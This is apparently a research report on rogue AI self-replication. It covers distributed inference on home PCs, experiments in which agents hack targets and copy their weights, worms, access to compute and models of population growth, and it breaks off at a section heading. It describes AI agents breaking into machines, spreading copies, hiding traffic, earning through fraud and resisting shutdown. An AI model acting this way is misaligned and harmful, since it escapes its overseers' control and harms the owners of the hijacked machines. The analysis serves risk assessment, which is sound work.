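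At 5 tokens a second, an agent would take more than two and a half hours to write the 46,000 tokens of a long programming task. Bandwidth matters much less. In the same tests, cutting it from 1,000 to 100 megabits a second did not measurably change how fast Llama 2 wrote short texts. Tool results involve more data, because the machines must pass on a list of numbers for every token the model reads. At 24 KiB per token, 46,000 tokens would require 1.1 GB per transfer, which would take about six minutes in total over four connections of 100 megabits a second.

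### Guessing ahead and serving many agents

Speculative decoding can help more here than on a single machine, because one trip through all the machines can confirm several tokens. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, compare the time for k tokens on N machines:

without guessing = k × (t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁)

with k correct guesses per trip = k × t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁

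Here t₀ is the computing time per token and t₁ is the delay of one transfer. If each trip takes four transfers of 50 milliseconds, the network limits output to 5 tokens a second with one token per trip, or 20 with four. Song and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 2.6 times, but they used data-center machines with links of 100 gigabits a second, so their results don't show how much an agent would gain over the internet.

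A test over a real internet connection produced a much smaller gain. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) split models between a local gaming card and a rented A100, with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds. The program had no draft model and took its guesses from word sequences that came up in earlier attempts. Each round trip yielded only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens on average. A draft model would probably do better.

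Guessing also increases the amount of data, since the machines have to pass on a result for every guess, including the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth at which it starts to pay off. Leaving out differences in computing time, it is:

minimum bandwidth ≈ sessions × (guesses − accepted tokens) × data per token / ((accepted tokens − 1) × delay)

In the main test, which used the 30-billion-parameter model LLaMA-30B, each token takes 13 KB to send. If the program sends 16 guessed tokens at a time, the model accepts three and each transfer has a delay of 50 milliseconds, guessing speeds up a single session only above about 14 megabits a second. Most home connections can supply that, but 32 sessions at once need over 430 megabits a second. The measurements roughly match these estimates. With 32 sessions, guessing raised total output by 1 percent at 500 megabits a second and lowered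 it from 95 to 75 tokens a second at 250 megabits a second.

Serving many sessions makes better use of the hardware, because a machine can work for one agent while another agent's result is in transit, but it doesn't make any single agent faster. Chen and colleagues' system, BloomBee, ran LLaMA-30B on an A100 in California and two gaming cards in New Jersey and Canada. It generated 108 tokens a second across 32 sessions, or only 3.4 for each. The test used sequences of 128 tokens, and far fewer than 32 agents would fill the cards' memory if each had 92,000 tokens of context.

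### Systems on the internet and on a desk

*Petals* (2022) introduced the best-known system of this kind, a network in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. In the largest real-world trial, Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on 14 small servers in private homes and university labs across Europe and North America. The system generated 0.83 tokens a second, which is too slow for a long agent task but several times faster than the theoretical best of 0.18 for a single GPU that loads the weights from main memory as needed.

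Parallax, a newer system, tries to use as few machines as possible for each copy of the model and to keep them in one region. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it to run Qwen3-32B on seven gaming cards in separate data centers, and it completed up to 3.6 times as many requests per second as an earlier system. They don't report tokens per second, so the result can't be compared with Petals's. The average delay between their machines was 10 milliseconds, and longer delays between homes would slow each session.

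Delays are shorter still within a home. In *Prima.cpp* (2025), four household devices, including a phone, shared a 70-billion-parameter model over Wi-Fi with delays of 3 to 7 milliseconds. Four such transfers per token would allow 35 to 80 tokens a second, so the devices are more likely than the network to limit the speed.

Computers joined by cable avoid the problem almost entirely. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) describes a cluster of four Macs with 1.5 TB of memory in total, worth nearly $40,000. The cluster ran a program called Exo, which used a new feature, RDMA, that lets one Mac read another's memory directly and cuts the delay from 300 microseconds to under 50. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports that the cluster ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters of which 32 billion are active, at 28.3 tokens a second. *Running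 a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports that a similar model ran at 25 tokens a second with RDMA and 5 with an ordinary connection over the same kind of cable. So even delays of a fraction of a millisecond can matter when machines exchange data often.

| System | Model | Machines | Tokens a second per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 servers on two continents | 0.8 |
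| Petals | Llama 2, 70 billion | 3 servers, simulated delay of 50 ms each way | 1.6 |
| BloomBee | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 servers in the US and Canada | 3.4 |
| Cunningham's program | Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | 2 machines, round trip of 80 ms | 7.8 to 8.7 |
| Exo | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 4 Macs joined by cable | 28.3 |

Rented machines can also have long delays between them. Cunningham rented cards in Texas from two companies. Vast.ai sent all traffic through Virginia, which raised the round trip to 200 to 400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens a second. RunPod allowed a direct connection, with a round trip of 80 to 100 milliseconds, and the same program reached 11 to 17 tokens a second.

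### When a machine leaves

If one machine shuts down, its part of the cache is lost and the whole session stops. To recover from this, Petals keeps a copy on the user's computer of everything sent to each machine. When a machine fails, the user's computer sends that machine's copy to another machine with the same layers, which rebuilds the cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a small version of BLOOM with texts of 1,024 tokens. When each transfer had a one in a thousand chance of failing, Petals slowed from 10.7 to 7.8 tokens a second, while a program that started over after every failure slowed from 15.5 to 0.5.

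Late in an agent's task, the copy would be much larger. At 24 KiB per token, 92,000 tokens take up 2.3 GB, which takes three minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. The network also needs spare machines that already hold the missing layers. Petals servers regularly check whether some layers have too few hosts and switch to hosting those layers. In a simulation of 206 servers, with the number online rising and falling daily between about 20 and 105, total output mostly stayed within 10 to 15 percent of the best possible.

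Parallax removes a departed machine from its list within seconds and sends new requests elsewhere. If no complete copy of the model remains, it reassigns all the layers. Tong and colleagues don't explain how a running session would recover its cache. In practice, the Mac cluster had no similar protection against losing a machine. Geerling tested early software that often failed, and he found it useful to have a script that rebooted all four Macs.

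### Reading and corrupting the computation

Petals users have to trust the other participants. Borzunov and colleagues warn that the servers running the model's first layers may be able to recover the user's text from the numbers they receive, and advise anyone with sensitive data to use only trusted servers. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) examines the same risk. In an example from *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), an attack recovers most of the words in a paragraph about a music video.

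Keeping more of the first layers on the user's own machine protects the user's text somewhat. In Cunningham's tests, an attacker recovered about 59 percent of the tokens when the user kept the first two layers and about 35 percent when the user kept the first eight. But Cunningham assumes that the attacker doesn't have the weights of those layers, which anyone can download if the model is open. An investigator who offered a machine to a network of rogue agents could therefore probably read much of what the agents were doing.

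A participant can also change what the model writes by sending back false results. Borzunov and colleagues propose that trusted machines send test requests and ban servers that answer incorrectly, or that users run each request through two separate chains of servers and compare the results. The second method at least doubles the work. Tong and colleagues describe no defence against spying or false results. An owner who connects Macs on a desk doesn't need one because no outsider takes part.

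### A large model on gaming PCs

A rogue population would need roughly 19 PCs to run one copy of GLM-5.2, which takes up about 370 GB at 4 bits per weight, if each PC's 24 GB card held 20 GB of the model. Each token would then take 20 transfers. At 50 milliseconds per transfer, the agent would write at most one token a second and need nearly 13 hours for 46,000 tokens. If the PCs were all in one region and each transfer took 10 milliseconds, the limit would be 5 tokens a second, and good guesses at upcoming tokens could raise it further.

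Keeping 19 gaming PCs running together would be hard. If each stays on for eight hours at a time, one of them shuts down every 25 minutes on average. The same PCs could instead run 19 separate copies of Qwen3.8-27B, each probably at tens of tokens a second, with no network delay and no risk that one shutdown stops the others. Pooling the PCs therefore makes sense only when the small model can't do the work at all and the agent can wait.

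### Marketplaces that rent out whole machines

Companies often call marketplaces such as Akash Network "decentralized" too, but these assign each job to a machine that can do it alone. Generating a token doesn't require sending data between machines over the internet, so network delay affects only the messages to and from the agent. For a tenant, this is ordinary rental from a different seller. The number of machines on such a marketplace doesn't show how large a model any of them can run, because a thousand separate 24 GB cards can't hold a 370 GB model unless someone splits the model across them.

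### Training over the internet

Training is harder to distribute than running a finished model. In ordinary training, many machines work on different text and share their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, one set of corrections is 144 GB, which would take more than three hours to send at 100 megabits a second.

Distributed runs avoid most of this traffic by having each participant train its own copy of the model for many steps, then share the combined change in heavily compressed form. Sharing every 30 steps with hundredfold compression would cut the three hours per step to an average of about four seconds.

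Templar, a project in which anyone can contribute computing power, used such a method to train a 72-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that participants joined and left during the run over ordinary internet connections. On standard tests, the finished model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size and much better than earlier models trained over the internet. A checking system scored the contributions, which matters when strangers take part. *SENTINEL* (2026) warns that when each participant trains only some of the layers, false results from a few of them can ruin the model within a few steps. It proposes catching false results by comparing each result with a running average.

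The American company Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 servers at a time, from 30 providers on three continents. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run that used distributed reinforcement learning to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 data-center cards, so it was not a distributed run. Nous Research, another American company, began training a 40-billion-parameter model over the internet in 2025.

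These participants were not ordinary home users. Borzunov and colleagues estimate that training all of BLOOM's weights takes almost 3 TB of graphics memory, or about 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, training a full copy of a 72-billion-parameter model takes more than 1.1 TB, so each participant holding one needs a large server. Successful runs over the internet therefore don't show that gaming PCs could train such a model.

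### Whether a population could improve its own model

A rogue population would find it much easier to adjust an existing model than to train a new one. It could train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Petals supports this over the internet. The user's computer stores the adapter, while the servers keep their own weights unchanged and can work on several users' adapters at once. On three A100s, BLOOM processed about 270 tokens a second in the forward direction and 83 in the backward direction, which works out the corrections. At those speeds, one pass over 3,000 agent sessions of 16,000 tokens each would take nearly nine days.

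There is little reason to spread this work across many machines for Qwen3.8-27B. At 8 bits, the model leaves most of an 80 GB card free for training an adapter. Training all its weights would take about 450 GB of memory, which fits on a rented server with eight H100s.

Reinforcement learning is better suited to scattered machines, because most of the work is attempting tasks, which each machine can do alone before sending back only the text of its attempt. A central server still has to calculate the corrections to the weights and send the new weights to every machine. Sending a 27 GB file to one machine takes 36 minutes at 100 megabits a second.

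Training a competitive model from scratch would require far more computing power. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for every token, and Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. For a 27-billion-parameter model, an H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 4 million hours, which would cost $11 million at the neocloud price. This excludes failed experiments and collecting the text.

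Even for an adapter, preparing the training may be harder than getting the computing power. The agents would need tasks with reliable checks and examples of better work than their own. In the studies where Qwen3.5-27B gained 7 to 12 points on Terminal-Bench, human researchers designed the training and supplied the sessions. A population of agents could generate its own sessions and keep the successful ones, or collect sessions from a larger open model, but these distributed runs didn't test whether agents could do this without people.

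## Experiments in which agents copy their own models to other machines

Copying a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. To copy itself, an agent has to move its model's weights to another machine, install an inference program and a harness there, and start both. Agents built on models of about 30 billion parameters have done all of this without help, but the target machines already had data-center GPUs.

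### Copying with access supplied

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether 32 open models could copy themselves to a container they had permission to use. A container is a software environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and this one had a single 80 GB Nvidia A800 card. The researchers gave the agent a login and told it to replicate itself there, without saying how. They left some necessary packages out of the installation list, so the agent had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the new model and harness both ran and answered a greeting.

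Each of the 32 models had ten trials, and 11 copied themselves at least once. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded seven times, as often as Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B, which would take up about 8 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, succeeded three times. In the team's first version of the experiment, described in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Llama 3.1 70B copied itself in 50 percent of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in 90 percent.

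Some of these copies probably used compressed weights. Mistral Large takes up 246 GB at 16 bits per weight. To fit on a single 80 GB card, it must have used fewer than 6 bits per weight, unless part of it stayed in the server's 1 TB of main memory. Pan and colleagues also report successful copies to targets with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space. But the original and the target were on the same physical server, so the agents didn't have to send any files over the internet.

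### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, made the task harder in May 2026. Their agents had the target's address but no login, and had to gain control of the machine before copying anything. With the open models, the agent that broke in then started a second agent to do the copying. The second agent began with an empty context window, so the record of the break-in didn't take up space in it.

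The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task. Claude's weights are closed, so the Claude agents copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

| Model | Cards running the model | Runs | Gained control | Moved the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100, 80 GB | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 A100, 80 GB | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
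| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 A100, 80 GB | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100, 80 GB each | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's servers | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's servers | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's servers | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |

The smallest open model, Qwen3.6-27B, did best, though the difference between 33 and 19 percent could be chance, and the two models used different harnesses. Qwen3.6-27B refused 11 further runs, and counting these as failures lowers its rate to 27 percent.

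Once it had control of the target, Qwen3.6-27B finished the copy in 16 of 28 runs, or 57 percent. That is close to the 70 percent that Pan and colleagues found for a model of similar size, given that they ran only ten trials. Qwen3.6-27B almost always moved the weights, and most of its failures came at the next stage, when it had to start the inference program. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, most runs failed before the weights had arrived, but every copy started once they had.

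All three versions of Claude gained control in nearly every run, but the share of working copies rose from 6 percent for the May 2025 model to 81 percent for the February 2026 model. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore in moving and installing a model. Small open models may improve in the same way. Qwen3.8-27B, released three months after the study, does much better than Qwen3.6-27B on long tasks, so it would probably produce more working copies, though this is a guess.

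According to Air and colleagues, full context windows and transfers that took too long caused most of the failures after the second agent started. More memory and a faster connection would prevent some of these failures. A home computer usually has less memory and a slower connection than the machines in the experiment.

### Copies that make further copies

In one trial, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B with a single prompt on a rented A100 in Canada. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and nobody intervened after the start. The researchers had configured each machine so that the same prompt led to the next target. This shows that such a chain is possible, but they describe only one, which is not enough to estimate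 a success rate.

The researchers measured success rates in the laboratory with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Excluding refusals, the first copy succeeded in 19 percent of runs, the second in 9 percent and the third in 6 percent. Each rate covers a single step, because the researchers started each later step from a saved working copy. At those rates, an unaided chain of three copies would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

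The copies gained control of the target in 64 percent of runs at the first step, 94 percent at the second and 96 percent at the third. The drop in success came after the break-in. At the second step, agents found the weights in 49 runs but moved them in only 22, possibly because each copy had to work from an installation that another agent had improvised, with its own folders and start-up scripts. The targets also differed from step to step, so the falling rates don't establish that copies deteriorate.

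### How long the weights take to move

The transfer time depends only on the size of the file and the speed of the slower end of the connection:

time in seconds = file size in gigabytes × 8,000 / speed in megabits a second

The speeds in the table are examples, with 20 megabits a second standing for a slow home upload and 1,000 for a good server connection.

| File | 20 megabits a second | 100 | 1,000 |
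|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B at 3.0 bits (10.1 GB) | 67 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B, LM Studio's file (16.1 GB) | 1.8 hours | 21 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncompressed (55.6 GB) | 6.2 hours | 74 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as Palisade copied it (119 GB) | 13 hours | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits (370 GB) | 41 hours | 8.2 hours | 49 minutes |

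If Qwen3.6-27B was uncompressed in the three-continent chain, its file was also about 55 GB. Copying it every 54 minutes would have required connections averaging at least 135 megabits a second, even if the agent spent all of that time on the transfer. The experiment's pace therefore depended on server connections. Uploading the same file from a home with a slow connection would take most of a working day, while a 3-bit file would take about an hour.

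In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face to the target instead of copying them from the sending machine, which the researchers had not suggested. Opus 4.6 did this most often. The sending machine then has to upload only the harness and the prompt, which helps on home connections because they usually download much faster than they upload. An agent that had retrained its own weights could not get those from a public site, but if it had trained only an adapter, it could download the original model and send the small adapter separately. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores a more radical alternative, in which a model writes the program and text to train its successor, but mostly with models of 1.2 million parameters or fewer.

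Published criticism also centers on file size. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told The Guardian that sending 100 GB through a company network for every new host would be very noticeable, as reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins makes a similar point and considers it infeasible for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to copy itself.

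Air and colleagues concede that large transfers and busy graphics processors are visible, but point out that both are routine wherever people run AI models. They add that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. That comparison overstates the agent's chance of going undetected, since most intrusions in such statistics probably don't involve moving 119 GB.

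O'Reilly's objection is strong for the 122-billion-parameter model on a monitored company network, but much weaker for a 10 or 16 GB file on a home connection, where nobody watches the traffic and a game download can be larger.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

RepliBench (Black et al., 2025) divides replication into obtaining resources, acquiring model weights, deploying a model on computing hardware and keeping it running. Early tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered part of the deployment step by asking agents to install Mistral-7B, a small open model, instead of a copy of themselves. Agents that fail to start the inference program on a familiar type of server may do worse on the varied machines outside data centers.

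According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task groups. This standard is lenient because, if attempts are independent, a 7 percent chance per attempt meets it (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). RepliBench also scores each task separately, so an agent could do well on all four parts and still fail to complete them in sequence.

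Anthropic tested a wider range of hardware in October 2026. A 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. This is the best evidence so far that a small model can adapt an installation to different machines, though a machine that can start a model may still run it too slowly to be useful.

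In another part of the study, the researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman spread Gemma 4 26B A4B across 15 Android TV boxes, with two layers on each, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. At 4.5 bits per weight, each would hold about 1 GB of the model. Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, so a long programming task of 46,000 tokens would take 33 hours.

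Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately, on a simulated network of eight Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Anthropic calls this an upper limit on real-world success because the simulated devices had no protection. One model directed the spread of another, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the test did not show self-replication. They are right under Pan and colleagues' definition, which requires the copy to have the same functions as the original and to survive without it.

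Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed many of the individual steps but struggled with the full sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic expects models of this size to complete the full sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that the study was interesting but had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) also quotes Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver, who found the prospect of an improvising worm troubling.

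An agent that spreads between machines may not need to install a model on each one. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm on a network of Linux, Windows and smart devices. The worm used the machines it had taken over either to run open models or to reach further targets. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that the worm's copying step worked 88 percent of the time. The researchers had supplied ready-made tools for that step, so the figure is weak evidence of whether an agent could install a model by itself.

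### From prepared servers to home computers

Air and colleagues acknowledge that they built easy targets. Each had one deliberate weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add. O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Michał Woźniak, another independent security expert, found the study interesting but saw no realistic danger to well-protected companies or banks, according to Qubit's *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le* (2026). Neither comment settles how the agents would do against poorly maintained home machines.

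The targets also had suitable graphics processors, and the agents knew where to find them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding a reachable, poorly protected machine with a large enough graphics card, but they did not test whether agents could find one.

Their paper nevertheless describes the result as within reach of consumer hardware, because Qwen3.6-27B is below Epoch AI's size limit for a 32 GB gaming card. But Palisade ran all its open models on data-center cards, and no run used a quantized model on a consumer machine. Quantizing to 4 or 5 bits does little harm on most other agent tasks, so limited context is more likely to be a problem than the quantized weights. On a 24 GB card, the agent that breaks in and the one that copies the files would have to share room for about 120,000 tokens if they ran at the same time.

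The software would also differ on gaming PCs. The agents installed vLLM, an inference program designed mainly for servers, on rented machines that all ran Linux. Most gaming PCs run Windows, and their graphics cards vary widely. A more informative test would start a compressed Qwen3.8-27B on one gaming PC and have it install a working copy on another over a home connection. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful once the copy first replied, but a gaming PC's owner may switch it off the same evening, so the test would also have to continue after that reply.

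## Estimates of how many rogue agents could be hosted

METR concluded in 2024 that a population of rogue agents could grow large enough to do the work of thousands or even millions of people. The agents would have to acquire and maintain computing power and other resources, and prevent anyone from shutting them down. METR still defines rogue replication this way.

If each 80 GB H100 holds eight agents built on Qwen3.8-27B, the 1,000 agents at the low end of METR's range need 125 cards, which rent for about $340 an hour in total. The million agents at the high end need 125,000 cards, which rent for about $3 billion a year in total.

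### The debate over access to computing power

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that AI safety researchers were neglecting agents that copy themselves and adapt. His argument depends on agents earning enough to rent their hardware. If a graphics processor costs $1 an hour, an agent that reliably earns $1 an hour can keep itself running, and any extra income can pay for copies. Segerie expected the population to level off eventually, but thought it would be nearly impossible to eliminate because one surviving copy could start it again.

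Critics replied in the comments that rogue agents would operate on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort avoiding detection. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with a small fraction of the computing power. One critic argued that it might be hard to stop the agents from making money through crime, but that it should be relatively easy to stop them from buying computing power.

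Others doubted that last step. They argued that rogue agents could recruit people to buy gaming graphics cards in shops or set up fake start-ups, and could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells so that losing one would not expose the rest. One commenter had just rented three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. But even the commenter who made the most detailed case for the agents thought that sellers could exclude them from most of the supply, and did not claim that the agents could get 5 percent of all graphics processors.

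The two sides therefore disagree less about hardware than they seem to. Guan and colleagues estimate from prices and analysts' reports that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-center processors in four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. If each processor ran eight agents, 5 percent of them could host 6 to 8 million agents, and 8,000 agents would need less than 0.01 percent of them. Sellers could therefore shut rogue agents out of nearly the whole market and still leave room for thousands. The critics' stronger point is that a population of that size would be far behind lawful users.

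Some commenters worried that rogue agents would matter most if AI companies agreed to slow down, since the agents would not take part. A critic answered that governments able to enforce a slowdown could also restrict the agents' access to hardware.

### What has changed since 2024

The amount of hardware needed for a single agent has fallen the most. In 2024, one commenter considered a frontier model whose weights might take 5 TB at 4 bits per weight. Those weights would fill eight servers with eight H100s each, which would cost about $175 an hour at today's prices, with no room left for a cache. Qwen3.8-27B is much less capable than a frontier model, but it fits on a gaming card, so a rogue population could now begin with one PC.

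Renting has become harder in the meantime, with higher prices, a shortage of cards for large orders and new US rules on customer checks.

METR assessed the threat again in late 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged that agents OpenAI might develop over the following six months were very unlikely to be able to replicate this way if progress continued on trend. METR measures an agent by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the agent completes half the time. Its worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours and 25 minutes. Agents would still be unable to reliably complete tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. One of METR's examples is setting up a language model so that it keeps running when hardware fails, which a population on borrowed PCs would need to do constantly.

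METR also expected agents to do worse outside benchmarks, particularly when police and fraud investigators were working against them. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, and the period it covered has since ended. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend.

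### Three worked cases

The number of agents running at one time is:

agents = machines held × agents per machine × share of time running

The table works this out for three cases, all with Qwen3.8-27B.

| | Home machines | Rented 80 GB cards | 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines held | 10,000 (assumed) | 1,000 (assumed) | 150,000 to 200,000 (share assumed, total estimated from sales) |
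| Agents per machine | 1 (assumed) | 8 (calculated from a measured context length) | 8 (calculated the same way) |
| Share of time running | 50% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Agents at one time | 5,000 | 8,000 | 1.2 to 1.6 million |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs on a real rogue population. The number of agents per card is the most reliable, because it follows from the model's architecture and the context lengths Kim recorded on long programming tasks. The number of machines held is the least reliable and affects the estimate most. The first case assumes 10,000 home machines. With 1,000 it gives 500 agents, and with 100,000 it gives 50,000.

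Home machines may also be available less than half the time. If a gaming PC is available for only 21 percent of the day, the estimate falls from 5,000 agents to 2,100. On the other hand, a 32 GB card has room for three agents.

The agents would need every suitable PC in a group of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Steam users to control 10,000 home machines with at least 16 GB of graphics memory. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, as a precedent. The precedent makes hosting agents this way plausible, but mining software doesn't need 10 GB of graphics memory.

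Money is the main obstacle in the rented case, since renting a thousand H100s costs $24 million a year. The third case would cost $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion a year, and the order would be too large to hide among ordinary customers.

Published scenarios have assumed much faster growth. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario in which people release self-copying agents from mid-2026, many with start-up money and instructions to earn more. The population is about 100,000 in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. At eight agents per card, 100,000 agents would need 12,500 H100s, which would cost $300 million a year. No one has reported a rogue population anywhere near that size.

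### From agents to workers

A count of agents is not a count of workers. Agents can work day and night and write faster than people do, but they fail at many jobs that a competent person would finish. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) corrects for speed with a simple conversion:

researcher-equivalents = tokens written per day / tokens per researcher-day

The paper counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher-day, which is the average number that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. It allows for this estimate being up to ten times too high or too low.

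If each of the 8,000 agents on rented cards writes 25 tokens a second without pausing, they produce about 17 billion tokens a day, the output of about 35,000 researchers (range 3,500 to 350,000). The same paper estimates that OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, or the output of 20 million researchers. OpenAI's capacity is nearly 600 times as large, regardless of how many tokens equal one researcher-day.

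The conversion assumes that the AI systems are as good as experts, and Qwen3.8-27B is not. One crude correction is to multiply by the share of tasks of a given kind that the model completes. It solved 39 percent of the long programming tasks in Kim's trial, which would reduce 35,000 to about 13,000 for that kind of work. Even this is too high, since someone or something has to find and discard the failed work. For a job the model can never finish, the number of human-equivalents is zero however many agents attempt it. A population of agents might therefore amount to thousands of workers at fraud or routine programming but none at designing better AI models, a difference that a single figure for human-equivalents does not show.

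Lawful users already run agents on a larger scale. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. The home and rented cases together come to 13,000 agents, less than half as many, and use a much weaker model. Crawley and Tanaka say that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem.

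The comparison supports the critics on one point, that a population of this size would not keep up with a leading company in AI research. It is less relevant to how much harm the agents could do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect, and humans review about 50 of the most serious cases a week. Nobody would check the actions of 13,000 rogue agents, which could defraud or break into many organizations without competing with Anthropic in AI research.

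### When a population grows

Whether a population grows depends on how many copies each agent makes and how many agents disappear:

net growth per agent = attempts × copies per success × success rate − share of agents lost

Suppose each agent makes one attempt a day to add another agent, and 10 percent of agents disappear each day because owners switch off machines or sellers close accounts. The break-even success rate is then 10 percent, regardless of how many agents there are. If 15 percent of attempts succeed, the population grows by 5 percent a day and doubles in about two weeks. If 5 percent succeed, it shrinks by 5 percent a day and halves in about the same time.

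Crawley and Tanaka count an agent only once it is running and can help add others. They do not count a copied file or a hijacked machine alone, and they count a controller with several subagents as one agent.

Their main argument is that cooperating agents may need a minimum population to survive. Agents that share discoveries may succeed more often as their number rises, so a group too small to replace its losses would die out, while a larger group of identical agents would keep growing. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

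To model this, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt to add agents as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree costs several times as much work as the one before, so extra agents help less and less. If the useful work rises as a power of the number of agents, N, the chance of success takes the form:

success rate for N agents = 1 − (1 − success rate for one) × N^(−k)

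The exponent k measures how much cooperation helps. In an invented example where one agent succeeds 5 percent of the time and the break-even rate is 10 percent, the threshold is 15 agents if k is 0.02, about 220 if k is 0.01, and about 50,000 if k is 0.005. No one has measured k for agents built on small open models, so the formula can't show whether 5,000 agents would be above the threshold. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory that is not meant for precise predictions. Even so, a test in which a few agents fail to spread doesn't rule out that thousands would spread.

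The model also assumes that suitable machines never run out and that a larger population doesn't lose a larger share of its agents. Both assumptions favour growth, because the agents would take the easiest machines first and defenders would put more effort into removing a more damaging population. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting the availability of machines and the share of agents lost change with population size, which could make growth level off, as Segerie expected.

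A population of agents that rents its machines grows by spending its profits on renting more. An agent on a shared H100 costs 34 cents an hour. If each agent earns 40 cents an hour and rent is due a month in advance, an agent's monthly profit covers 18 percent of a month's rent for another agent, and the population doubles in a little over four months. The population runs out of money if each agent earns 33 cents an hour, because that doesn't cover its rent.

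### Why laboratory success rates give absurd results

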